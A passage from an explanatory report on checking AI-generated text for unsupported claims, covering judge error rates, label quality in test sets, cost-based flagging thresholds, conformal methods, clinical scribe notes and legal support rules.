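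They also make it possible to correct a published pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from medical screening. Let θ be the true share of good answers, *f* the share of good answers that the judge flags, and *m* the share of bad answers that it passes. The expected pass rate *p* is then

*p* = θ(1 − *f*) + (1 − θ)*m*,

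and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *f* − *m*).

Suppose *f* is 10% and *m* is 30%. A model whose answers are good 90% of the time gets a pass rate of 84%, and one whose answers are good 50% of the time gets 60%. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the models from 40 points to 24.

The correction is only as precise as the estimates of *f* and *m*. With 100 good and 100 bad answers labeled by hand, the corrected figure of 90% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, no matter how many answers the judge graded.

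### Why the labels must match the criterion

Labels made under one criterion can't validate a checker built for the other. Suppose a sample of 100 claims contains 80 that are supported and true, 12 that are true but unsupported, and 8 that are unsupported and false. The table shows how a perfect source checker and a perfect truth checker would score against each set of labels.

| Checker | Labels | False alarms | Misses |
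|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect source check | Source | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect source check | Truth | 12 | 0 |
| Perfect truth check | Source | 0 | 12 |
| Perfect truth check | Truth | 0 | 0 |

Twelve of the source checker's 20 flags look wrong when scored against truth labels, although the checker has made no mistakes. The same mismatch between criterion and labels is probably the main reason GPT-5.4's kappa fell as low as 0.02 when Valjakka and colleagues gave it the source criterion and compared its verdicts with truth labels.

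Adjusting the checker to fit the wrong kind of label does further damage. A source checker can score better against truth labels only by passing true claims that aren't in the source and flagging false ones. Because the source doesn't show which are which, the team would in effect be training the checker to answer from memory.

A team that may need both checks should record two labels for each claim, one for support and one for truth. If the source is reliable, labelers need to look up only the claims it doesn't support. A separate class for claims that need outside knowledge, like the one Ding and colleagues use, preserves some of the same information with less work.

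### Wrong and doubtful labels in public test sets

Many teams start with a public test set instead of labeling their own claims. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 such sets. Each example has a document, a statement, and a label for whether the document supports the statement.

The researchers had four language models judge every example and explain their verdicts. They kept the examples where at least one model disagreed with the label and another model, acting as judge, approved the explanation on three criteria. This left 344 examples for human review. Two of the researchers judged each one, which took about four minutes on average.

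The two readers decided that 117 labels were wrong (6.7% of the 1,749) and 159 examples were ambiguous (9.1%). In the other 68 examples, the model was wrong. The readers' first answers matched only 52% of the time, so they reviewed many cases again.

About a fifth of the ambiguous examples depended on what the reader knew. In one, the document used "United" and the statement used "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. Others were ambiguous because of rounding, words with two meanings, or incomplete information in the document.

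Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and ranked nine checkers again. The table shows the five that had ranked highest. The score is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements, times 100.

| Checker | Score before | Score after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 | 5 |
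| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 | 3 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 | 4 |

Before the cleaning, a team might have chosen MiniCheck, a small trained model, over o1. Afterward, o1 was four points ahead.

The new ranking may be somewhat unfair to MiniCheck. People reread an example only if a language model had disputed its label, so a wrong label stayed in if all four models agreed with it. Rechecking only the disputed labels can raise the score of the model that disputed them but never lower it. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but o1 and the others probably judge examples similarly. Seo and colleagues also warn that the 16% rate of wrong or ambiguous examples doesn't apply to the original test sets. They had already filtered out over 40% of the raw examples, mostly because the statement made no sense by itself.

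Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*. Two people reread summaries where GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed with the existing label. When both models disagreed with the label, the readers agreed with the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other. Gemini's measured accuracy on the first dataset rose by 8.5 points. But the readers could see the models' reasons, and they used their own definitions of hallucination instead of a written one. If they couldn't agree, the models' verdicts counted as votes. Some of the old labels were surely wrong, but this procedure would have favored the models even if the labels had been right.

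Many studies use RAGTruth to test checkers, but its labels have problems. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* compares them with a revised set and finds 1,546 cases that differ. In 676 of them, the original annotators had marked no error. One source gave the number of people with an illness as 100 (95 passengers and 5 crew), and a model changed this to "100 passengers and 5 crew", an error that a tired reader could easily miss.

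A team rechecking its labels should therefore also reread a random selection of the undisputed ones, and hide the checker's verdict from the people doing the rereading. Examples that are still ambiguous should go in a separate group or carry every label that a reasonable person could defend. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that a judge selected by the usual method, which allows one correct label per item, performed 34% worse than one selected by a method that allowed several.

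### Giving the judge labeled examples

Labels can also improve a checker. Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to each language model's prompt, and nearly all the models improved. The examples also made some models stricter. With them, o1 accepted 17 of the 32 ambiguous statements that depended on outside knowledge, down from 27.

Examples about the same source help more. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) presents FaithJudge, a judge built around the FaithBench data, which has ten labeled summaries of each article. To judge one summary, FaithJudge uses the other nine as examples, along with the passages people marked, the labels they chose and the parts of the article they cited.

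The next table gives balanced accuracy on FaithBench with and without these examples. The middle column uses instructions from FACTS Grounding, and both columns leave out summaries labeled benign or questionable.

| Model acting as judge | No examples | Nine labeled summaries |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

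The smallest model did not improve, perhaps because it couldn't make use of such a long prompt. The method also helped o3-mini on RAGTruth, where balanced accuracy rose from 80% to 85% for summaries and from 75% to 85% for business descriptions written from data.

To judge a summary, FaithJudge needs other, labeled summaries of the same document, so it can't check a summary of a new document that has none. It suits a fixed test, where a company could label several summaries of each of 50 documents once, then use them to judge every new model's summaries of those documents.

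Tamber and colleagues also report how FaithJudge handled summaries with each FaithBench label. It passed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted content. It flagged 27 of the 203 consistent summaries and 34 of the 84 whose worst fault was benign (roughly, a true addition). Its error rates therefore depend on how the test classifies those 84. These counts leave out the questionable summaries.

| Treatment of benign summaries | False alarms | Misses |
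|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 27 of 203 (13%) | 74 of 396 (19%) |
| Count them as bad, as in a source check | 27 of 203 (13%) | 124 of 480 (26%) |
| Count them as good, as in a truth check | 61 of 287 (21%) | 74 of 396 (19%) |

The last row only approximates a truth check, because FaithBench labels corrections of source errors as unwanted. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a passage says that water has a smell and the summary calls it odorless.

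### From costs to a threshold

Many checkers return a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before a claim gets a flag. The right threshold depends on the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is bad, *A* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, in any unit, such as minutes of staff time. Correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and passing it has an expected cost of *pM*. Flagging is cheaper when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*A*, which rearranges to

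*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

If a false alarm does 2 units of harm and a miss does 10, the threshold is 2/(2 + 10), or about 17%. The checker should flag any claim whose chance of being bad is above that, even if the claim is probably fine.

The formula needs a probability, and a raw score usually isn't one. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* states that its detector's score only ranks answers from more to less doubtful. A team can use its labeled sample to convert scores into probabilities. If 30 of the 200 claims that scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were bad, a new claim in that range has about a 15% chance of being bad. The team can instead try several thresholds on the sample and keep the one with the lowest total cost. It then needs other labeled claims to measure the error rates, because a threshold chosen to fit one sample will look better on that sample than on other claims.

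The relative harm of misses and false alarms can also decide between checkers with nearly the same balanced accuracy, such as the judges described earlier, pplx (3.2% false alarms and 31.5% misses) and gpt-6-sol (28.8% and 5.9%). Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are bad and each false alarm has a weight of 2. If each miss has a weight of 10, the weighted errors total about 373 for pplx and 577 for gpt-6-sol. If each miss has a weight of 50, the totals are about 1,633 and 813. The totals are equal when a miss has a weight of 18, nine times that of a false alarm.

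### When true additions have a cost of their own

With only two outcomes, a true addition must count as either good or bad. For example, a claim might have a 70% chance of being supported, a 25% chance of being a true addition and a 5% chance of being false. Under the truth criterion, only a false claim is bad, so the chance that this one is bad is 5%. That is below the 17% threshold, so the claim passes. Under the source criterion, a true addition is also bad, so the chance is 30% and the check flags the claim.

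The way out is to give each outcome its own costs. Here are two invented sets, where "block" means removing the claim or holding it back:

| Claim | Chance | Pass, set 1 | Block, set 1 | Pass, set 2 | Block, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 70% | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| True addition | 25% | 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| False | 5% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Expected cost | | 0.625 | 1.65 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

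In the first set, a true addition does slight harm, and readers lose something if the checker blocks it. Passing the claim has an expected loss of 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.625, and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.70 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.65, so the checker should pass it. In the second set, a true addition is nearly as harmful as a false claim, perhaps because others will cite the text as a record of what the source contains. The expected loss is now 0.25 × 8 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.5 for passing and 0.70 × 2 = 1.4 for blocking, so the checker should block the same claim on the same evidence.

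For this claim, the decision reverses when passing a true addition does 3.6 more harm than blocking one. A team therefore needs only a reasonable idea of whether the difference is above or below that figure, not an exact estimate of each harm. These harms differ between medical notes, legal research and drug marketing.

If the source may be wrong, supported claims need two rows, one for true claims and one for false ones. The probabilities also have to come from both checks, because a source check alone can't separate the 25% from the 5%.

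### Sending doubtful claims to a person

A checker can also send a claim to a person, which makes sense when the loss from the review is smaller than the loss from the errors it would prevent. Suppose each claim is either good or bad, the reviewer is always right, and the losses are 0.5 for a review, 2 for a false alarm and 10 for a miss. The checker should then pass claims with less than a 5% chance of being bad (0.5/10), block those with more than a 75% chance (1 − 0.5/2), and send the rest to the reviewer.

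In the example with three outcomes, a review is worth up to 0.5 under the first set of costs. The reviewer would catch the false claim but would still pass a true addition, at its usual small cost. Under the second set, a review is worth up to 1.4, because the reviewer could pass the claim if it is supported and block it otherwise, so there would be no cost from errors.

*HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, 20 of which contained errors of the kind it studies. A trained version of the open model Qwen3-32B flagged 272 reviews, including all 20. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 with a false alarm rate of 0.3%, or three or four reviews. Someone using the Qwen model would have to read about 250 more reviews to find the other three, or over 80 for each one. That much extra reading would be reasonable if a missed error could be as serious as a fatal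 drug dose, but not if it were only a spelling mistake.

Repeating the check can help decide which flagged items to review first. In the audit described earlier, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* compares four versions of an experiment. Of the 55 items flagged in all four, 56% were real errors, compared with 26% of the 50 items flagged in only one. Both groups are small, and nearly half of the flags in the first group were wrong or doubtful, so a repeated flag is only a reason to review an item sooner.

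Reviewers make mistakes, as the TRIVIA+ annotators did, and they get tired. They need to see the claim, the passage and the checker's reason together. They should also receive a few claims that the checker passed, mixed in at random, because they can't find the checker's misses if they see only flagged claims. Passing only the claims with the highest confidence scores keeps misses low, but it can leave a long queue for review. When Ding and colleagues tested such a rule, GPT-5 left almost 40% of sentences for another check.

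### What conformal methods guarantee

Some researchers choose the threshold with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that limits how often errors get through without assuming that the scores are accurate. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes a version for generated text that Mohri and Hashimoto introduced. It works as follows:

1. Collect *n* responses, split them into claims, and label each claim good or bad.
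2. Have the checker score each claim, with higher scores for claims it trusts more.
3. For each response, record the highest score that any bad claim received, or zero if there were no bad claims.
4. Sort these *n* numbers from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the failure rate the team will accept.
5. In each new response, delete every claim that scores no higher than that number.

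With 99 labeled responses and α at 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest of their highest bad scores. If the new response comes from the same mix as the labeled ones, its highest bad score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the order. So there is at least a 90% chance that this score is no higher than the threshold, and the method then deletes every bad claim.

The guarantee covers whole responses, so it is stricter than a promise that 90% of claims are good. But it is an average over many responses, so it could hold overall while failing badly for one kind of document, such as long transcripts. It also depends on new responses resembling the labeled ones, so the team needs new labels if it changes the model that writes the responses or starts using the checker in another department.

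The method doesn't guarantee how much text remains. An empty response contains no bad claims, so a useless checker could meet the target by deleting nearly everything. Rehman (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested the method on answers by GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B. Stricter targets raised the share of fully supported responses, but they also removed more claims and left more answers empty. If a model is good enough that only 8% of its responses contain a bad claim, it already meets a 90% target, and the method deletes nothing.

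The labels determine which claims count as bad. These papers call the property "factuality", but if the labels record whether the source supports a claim, the guarantee is about support, and the method may delete true claims that the source doesn't support. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which uses targets of 90% and 95%, counts a claim as factual only if an automated verifier labels it as supported. Its guarantee therefore covers agreement with the verifier and doesn't protect against bad claims that the verifier accepts.

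Deleting claims one at a time can also break an argument. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that the original method treats each claim as independent, which suits a biography better than a chain of reasoning. If a response gives the number of patients, the number who dropped out and the resulting percentage, the method might delete both numbers and keep the percentage. A later version records the dependencies between claims and keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims that one depends on, but someone has to supply those dependencies correctly.

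## Checking medical notes and summaries

Many doctors now use *ambient scribes*, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note from a transcript. Even a good note contains a lot that nobody said, because doctors write for other doctors, in medical vocabulary, and include what they concluded as well as what they heard. This complicates checking the draft against the transcript.

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript that shows the problem. A man has had burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks, mostly after meals and sometimes at night. He has some nausea but no vomiting. He takes ibuprofen almost every day and Zestril for his blood pressure, and penicillin once gave him a rash. The doctor presses on his stomach and finds it tender. The doctor then orders a test for *H. pylori* (a bacterium that can cause ulcers),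 stops the ibuprofen and starts a drug to protect the stomach lining, but never names a diagnosis.

The model's note rewords "no vomiting" in this conversation as "without emesis", which means the same thing, and replaces Zestril with the drug's generic name, lisinopril. It lists peptic ulcer disease and gastroesophageal reflux disease (GERD) as diagnoses, which are conclusions from what the man said. It also describes him as "Alert, in no acute distress", a stock phrase for a patient who looks well, but the transcript contains no such observation.

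The note follows the common SOAP format, which has four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination findings and measurements), assessment (what the doctor thinks is wrong) and plan.

### What each error costs

A false entry can lead to the wrong treatment. If the note had stated that the man had no allergies, a colleague might have missed his penicillin allergy and prescribed amoxicillin, a penicillin commonly used against *H. pylori*. Doctors also copy old notes into new ones, so a false entry can stay in the record for years.

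A plausible entry about something nobody said or examined can do harm even when it is true. "Lungs clear" implies that somebody listened to the patient's lungs. If nobody did, the entry is misleading even if the lungs are healthy, and it may lead the next doctor to skip the examination. Checking only whether the lungs are clear would miss this problem. The American Bazaar's *The ambient AI scribe illusion* (2026), an opinion article, reports that investigators have found examination results in notes from visits where no such examination took place. According to AI Productivity's *Ontario Auditor*, which cites CBC News, a government audit in Ontario found that an AI scribe had added details nobody mentioned.

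Checking can also do harm by removing a useful inference. Without "peptic ulcer disease", a colleague reading the man's note would see a breath test and a new drug with no stated reason for either. The doctor can put the diagnosis back, but that takes time, and scribes are used largely to save time. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study of five American hospitals in which scribes were associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day. A checker that raises many false alarms could use up all 16 minutes.

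### A judge that accepts clinical inference

Vachhani and colleagues at Augnito, which makes clinical documentation software, argue that most of what a strict check flags in a medical note is sound clinical reasoning. They collected 100 anonymized transcripts from several specialties, had a language model write a SOAP note for each, and sorted the possible claims into five tiers. "Hallucinated" here covers both unsupported and contradicted claims.

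| Tier | Source | Note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| 2. Paraphrase or drug name | "Pain after every meal"; Glucophage | Postprandial pain; metformin | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning stomach pain and antacid use | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
| 4. Speculated overreach | "No family history" | Family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
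| 5. Contradiction | Patient denies drinking alcohol | An alcohol-related condition | Hallucinated |

Two versions of a judge then checked the notes. The literal judge had to flag any claim nobody had directly stated in the conversation. The inference-aware judge also accepted medical synonyms, standard summary phrases and any inference a trained clinician would draw. For each claim, it received relevant entries from standard medical terminologies and lists of drug names. It could flag a claim only after looking for a direct mention, a synonym and a reasonable inference, in that order. It still had to flag some claims, including a dose with no equivalent in the source and a test nobody had mentioned.

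The literal judge flagged 35.2% of claims on average, the inference-aware judge 9.1%, and human annotators 10.4%. Vachhani and colleagues conclude that the literal judge's extra flags came from the design of the check, not from errors in the notes.

Some of the extra flags are surely false alarms. The literal judge flagged "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because he had said "Zestril". No clinician would find those flags useful, and dismissing them would take time. Suppose a note has 40 claims and a doctor needs 20 seconds to dismiss a false alarm. If the whole gap between 35.2% and 10.4% consists of false alarms, each note has about ten of them. Dismissing ten takes more than three minutes, so the doctor would use up the 16 minutes saved by the time she finished the fifth patient's note.

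But a medical dictionary and a list of drug names would be enough to handle "emesis" and "lisinopril", without requiring the judge to accept diagnoses that nobody made. The study doesn't report how many of the extra flags fell on synonyms and how many on diagnoses or stock phrases, so it can't show how much of the improvement required clinical inference. The inference-aware judge's prompt, reference material and method of searching the facts from the conversation also all changed at the same time.

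Similar rates don't show that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims, either. If people flag 104 claims in 1,000 and the judge flags 91, the two lists could have anywhere from 0 to 91 claims in common. Two raters who flagged claims at random at these rates would agree on about 82% of all the claims. The study gives no figure for agreement on individual claims and doesn't describe the annotators' instructions. One doctor is thanked in it for manually verifying the notes. If that doctor also accepted reasonable inferences, the similar rates may only mean that the doctor and the judge applied a similar rule.

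There is little evidence that the lenient judge still catches dangerous errors. The table's example of overreach is really a contradiction, since the patient had said there was no family history. The table has no example of the hard case, a plausible detail with weak support. The study gives a better example of overreach elsewhere, a family history of colorectal cancer with no basis in the transcript, and reports that both judges flagged it. It attributes this claim and an invented allergy to sulfonamides to the stomach patient's case, but neither appears in the note it publishes for him.

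That note does contain several claims that would make a good test:

| Claim in the note | What the transcript contains |
|---|---|
| The patient is 54. | No age |
| He has a "15 pack-year" smoking history. | He smoked for about 15 years, but gives no amount |
| He is alert and in no acute distress. | No such remark and no vital signs |
| He has peptic ulcer disease. | His symptoms, daily ibuprofen and a test for *H. pylori* |
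| The plan is to consider a specialist referral if symptoms persist. | A follow-up visit in four weeks, or sooner if needed |

A pack-year is a pack of cigarettes a day for a year, so "15 pack-year" assumes that he smoked exactly one pack a day. The study doesn't list verdicts for his age or smoking, but it reports that the inference-aware judge accepted the other three claims, which are harder to defend than "emesis". The explanation for accepting "no acute distress" is that the patient's vital signs were normal, but the transcript doesn't include any. The tiers allow "likely" peptic ulcer disease, but the note states the disease as a fact while the test is still pending. The doctor didn't propose the referral.

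The rules for the plan also conflict with each other. A test that nobody mentioned is supposed to fail the check. Yet Vachhani and colleagues count it as a mistake when the literal judge flags an order for an HbA1c (a blood test for diabetes) in a patient with classic symptoms. Ordering that test would be good medicine, but if the doctor didn't order it, the note records an order that nobody gave, and readers will assume the result is on its way.

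### The case for a strict rule

Piya and Beheshti don't allow their judge to use clinical knowledge at all. They think the typical error in a clinical summary is fluent and medically reasonable, so a judge that passes whatever seems reasonable will pass the errors too. The ban is also meant to reduce confirmation bias, since a judge using clinical knowledge may treat an ambiguous line as support for an expected finding.

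In one example, a scan of a patient with headaches found a mass inside his skull and what was probably an enlarged lymph node. The report raised the possibility of a benign tumor, and the laboratory result was pending. The model's summary described the node as spreading cancer and gave the pending result as a benign tumor. The strict judge flagged both claims because the source left the question open, though a lenient judge could find a clinical argument for either.

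Another argument for strictness is that it raises questions about a diagnosis while the doctor who saw the patient can still answer them. That doctor knows whether they suspected an ulcer and can restore the diagnosis in seconds. A colleague who reads the note a year later can't tell whether the doctor or the software inferred it.

This only works if a flag leads to a question. In Piya and Beheshti's system, AgenticSum, a model automatically rewrites the flagged passages, so a useful inference could disappear before any doctor sees it. In their test, 23 raters, only some of whom had medical training, scored the unsupported content in three cases from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). The average scores were between 3.7 and 4.1 before the rewriting and about 2 afterward, but nobody asked the raters whether the rewriting had removed anything useful.

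The strict rule also seems better suited to hospital records than to transcripts of visits. Doctors often don't say a diagnosis aloud during a visit, so its absence from a transcript means little. In a hospital record, they have already had the chance to write down what they think, so a diagnosis that appears only in the summary is much more likely to be the model's own.

 

### What doctors found in 450 notes

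Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check GPT-4's medical notes by hand. GPT-4 wrote the notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, in 18 experiments of 25 notes each. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript with the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

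| | Unsupported sentences in the notes | Sentences omitted from the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 | 49,590 |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues correctly emphasize that an unsupported sentence was more likely to be major than an omission. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major unsupported sentences by more than three to one. To find omissions, a checker has to work in the other direction, from the transcript to the note.

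Of the 191 unsupported sentences, 82 were fabrications and 56 denied something relevant in the transcript. Another 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 gave a cause for a condition without explicit support. Major errors were most common in the plan, which often contains instructions that colleagues or patients will follow.

The 1.47% doesn't contradict the Augnito figures, even though these doctors used a fairly strict criterion. They counted sentences instead of claims, and many of the prompts required GPT-4 to leave out anything the transcript didn't explicitly mention. Some also prohibited linking a condition to a cause unless the doctor had. A scribe with such instructions makes fewer inferences that a checker could dispute.

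Changes to the prompt and workflow had a large effect on the number of errors. One set of 25 notes had four major unsupported sentences and 24 major omissions. A revised prompt, which asked for important negative findings and let the model write "unknown", reduced the unsupported sentences to one and the omissions to 10. When GPT-4 extracted a list of facts before writing, there were 25 major unsupported sentences and 47 major omissions. The team compared prompts on the same consultations, so the best results may somewhat overstate performance. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product used the first prompts they tested.

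In one experiment, clinicians also wrote notes from the transcripts. Their notes had slightly more unsupported content than the model's but fewer omissions.

Results for real products vary. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that over 80% of notes in a pilot had no significant errors, but a few had errors that could have caused serious harm. They advise health systems to run their own pilot first and have clinicians keep reviewing every note. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study in which AI scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organization and usefulness. According to RT Magazine's *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes*, the study compared 11 tools with 18 clinicians on recordings of standardized visits,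 and the researchers recommend using AI scribes only for drafts.

Published rates of hallucination in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of such summaries. Because the range is so wide, a rate means little without the criterion for a hallucination and the unit counted. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analyzed the risks to patients.

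### Checking against the whole record

A transcript leaves out what the doctor already knew. The stomach patient's doctor refers to the chart twice, once about the ibuprofen and once about the patient's high blood pressure. The chart presumably gives his age too, so "54" might be supported by the record but not by the transcript.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks summaries against the patient's whole record. It splits a summary into claims and the patient's earlier notes into short facts, then retrieves up to 50 relevant facts for each claim. Llama 3.1 70B then labels the claim "supported", "not supported" (contradicted or only partly supported) or "not addressed". One summary stated that a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, but the nurses' notes gave a procedure as the reason, so the claim was "not supported". The summary also stated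 that he had been vomiting, which the record didn't mention, so that claim was "not addressed".

The researchers tested VeriFact on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, mostly using notes from intensive care. Each patient had one summary written by a doctor and one by Llama. Three clinicians labeled every claim, with further review when all three disagreed. The table shows how often one version of VeriFact agreed with the final labels on claims from Llama's summaries.

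| Facts retrieved per claim | Current hospital stay only | Whole record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.6% | 70.9% |
| 10 | 72.8% | 77.3% |
| 25 | 81.1% | 85.3% |
| 50 | 83.6% | 88.8% |

Widening the source added four or five points. Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the clinicians had labeled the claims using the whole record. Retrieving more facts produced a much larger improvement, which suggests that many of the verdicts were wrong because the search had missed the evidence.

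The clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of these claims, so VeriFact looks about as good as a clinician overall, but most of the claims were plainly supported. Among claims that at least one clinician labeled "not supported", agreement was only 34%, about what you'd expect if one clinician usually objected and the other two didn't. The clinicians' labels are therefore least reliable on the claims that matter most for a checker.

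A wider source also gives the judge more chances to make an inference. For example, one claim was that a patient became confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of his methadone. A nurse had recorded the mix-up, but the doctors attributed the confusion to an infection in their notes. VeriFact labeled the claim "not supported" when the facts were in order of relevance, but "supported" when the same facts were in order of time. It cited the nurse's note for the second verdict, though the nurse hadn't written that the Ambien caused anything. The order of the facts made little difference to overall agreement.

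The judge's medical knowledge can be wrong as well. VeriFact's prompt shows the judge how to draw clinical inferences with a worked example that contains a mistake. The example's answer calls a patient's HbA1c of 6.8% "within normal range", but doctors generally diagnose diabetes from 6.5%. The example's verdict, that the result doesn't show poorly controlled diabetes, is still reasonable.

VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors. Even when it only had to decide whether a claim was supported, it agreed with the clinicians' labels about 79% of the time. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), who published the dataset as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, explain that those doctors had also read notes from other wards and talked to patients and colleagues. Much of what they knew was not in the record that VeriFact searched. A checker may therefore flag a doctor's corrections to a scribe's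 draft.

Records contain errors too, and VeriFact treats all of them as true. A doctor may correct a mistake in a new note while the old one stays in the file, where a search can still find it. Suppose the stomach patient's record has his date of birth, a normal chest examination from last year and an old list with a drug he has since stopped. A wider source would then have these effects on three claims about today's visit:

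| Claim | Today's transcript | Whole record | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is 54. | Unsupported | Supported | The record |
| His lungs are clear. | Unsupported | May pass because of last year's examination | The transcript |
| He takes the drug he has stopped. | Unsupported | May pass because of the old list | The current medication list |

### A rule for each part of the note

Different parts of a note should be checked against different sources, with different rules about what can be inferred. The scheme below assumes that a doctor reviews the draft soon after the visit.

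| Part of the note | Check against | What passes | If a claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, doses and allergies | Today's transcript and the current lists | Exact amounts and frequencies, with brand and generic names treated as equal | Hold the note until the doctor decides |
| Examination | Today's transcript | Findings the doctor spoke aloud, in medical terms | The doctor confirms the finding, or it comes out |
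| History | Today's transcript, then dated entries in the record | The patient's words in medical terms | Show the doctor the nearest passage |
| Assessment | Today's transcript and the record | Diagnoses a doctor has stated, with the same certainty | Keep it as a labeled suggestion |
| Plan | Today's transcript | What the doctor decided | Move it to a separate list of suggestions |

Doses and measurements need the strictest rule, because a wrong number looks as plausible as a right one. Sometimes the best option is not to use the model for them at all. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system used in several Taiwanese hospitals. Its model sometimes produced an average body temperature that wasn't in the record. Stricter prompts and review by nurses didn't reduce the risk enough, so the team stopped using the model to organize vital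 signs and displayed the recorded values directly. They still used it to summarize the text of radiology and examination reports.

When checking examination findings, the checker shouldn't accept a stock phrase just because the patient seems well. But a recording can't capture everything a doctor sees. The patient with the tender stomach may have looked alert and comfortable, and only the doctor can say so. The draft could include a question for the doctor and omit the phrase unless the doctor confirms it. Doctors who use scribes can avoid many of these questions by saying their findings aloud, as this one did with the tenderness.

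The history mostly requires translating the man's words into medical terms. "Denies melena" is a fair version of his answer because the doctor asked about black or tarry stools (melena means black stools caused by bleeding). If the doctor hadn't asked, the phrase would record a question and an answer that never happened. His smoking history should stay at "about 15 years" until somebody asks how much he smoked.

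*DOSSIER*, a system for checking claims against health records, takes facts about the patient from the record and general medical knowledge from a separate database. A checker built this way can confirm that Zestril is lisinopril without relying on the judge's memory, but evidence that the patient takes it still has to come from the record or the patient.

A strict check would remove more useful material from the assessment than from any other section, so a claim that fails there should be labelled instead of deleted. For the stomach patient, the draft could read "Possible peptic ulcer disease (suggested by the symptoms and daily ibuprofen; not stated by the doctor)". The doctor can then accept, change or delete it. The specialist referral would go on the list of suggestions, because a colleague who saw it in the plan would assume the doctor had chosen it.

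The threshold for flagging an error can also differ between parts of a note. If missing a wrong dose is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the checker should flag any dose with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. An error in a labeled suggestion in the assessment does less harm, because the doctor has already been told to question it.

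## Checking legal, financial and drug-marketing text

Regulators and courts have already partly decided what counts as support for claims in court filings, financial advertising and drug marketing, whereas a team that builds a checker for medical notes has to decide this for itself. Several American rules require people to have support for what they state, so a true but unsupported statement can break them. The rules differ in what counts as support and in how far a writer may go beyond it.

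### Evidence for what a lawyer tells a court

Under Rule 11(b)(3) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document in a civil case certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its factual claims "have evidentiary support". If the lawyer expects to find the evidence for a claim later, the lawyer must say so in the document.

A lawyer who has good evidence for a claim doesn't break the rule if the claim turns out to be false. But a lawyer who accuses a company of shredding documents on nothing but a hunch does break it, even if a witness later confirms the shredding.

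In *Lucas v. Duncan* (2009), the D.C. Circuit decided whether inferences count as support. Theodore Lucas sued the US Department of Education after it promoted a younger employee. His lawyer, John Karl, wrote that an official had "refused to respond" to written questions, though the record showed only that the official hadn't answered. A magistrate judge fined Karl $3,000 for stating this and other inferences as facts.

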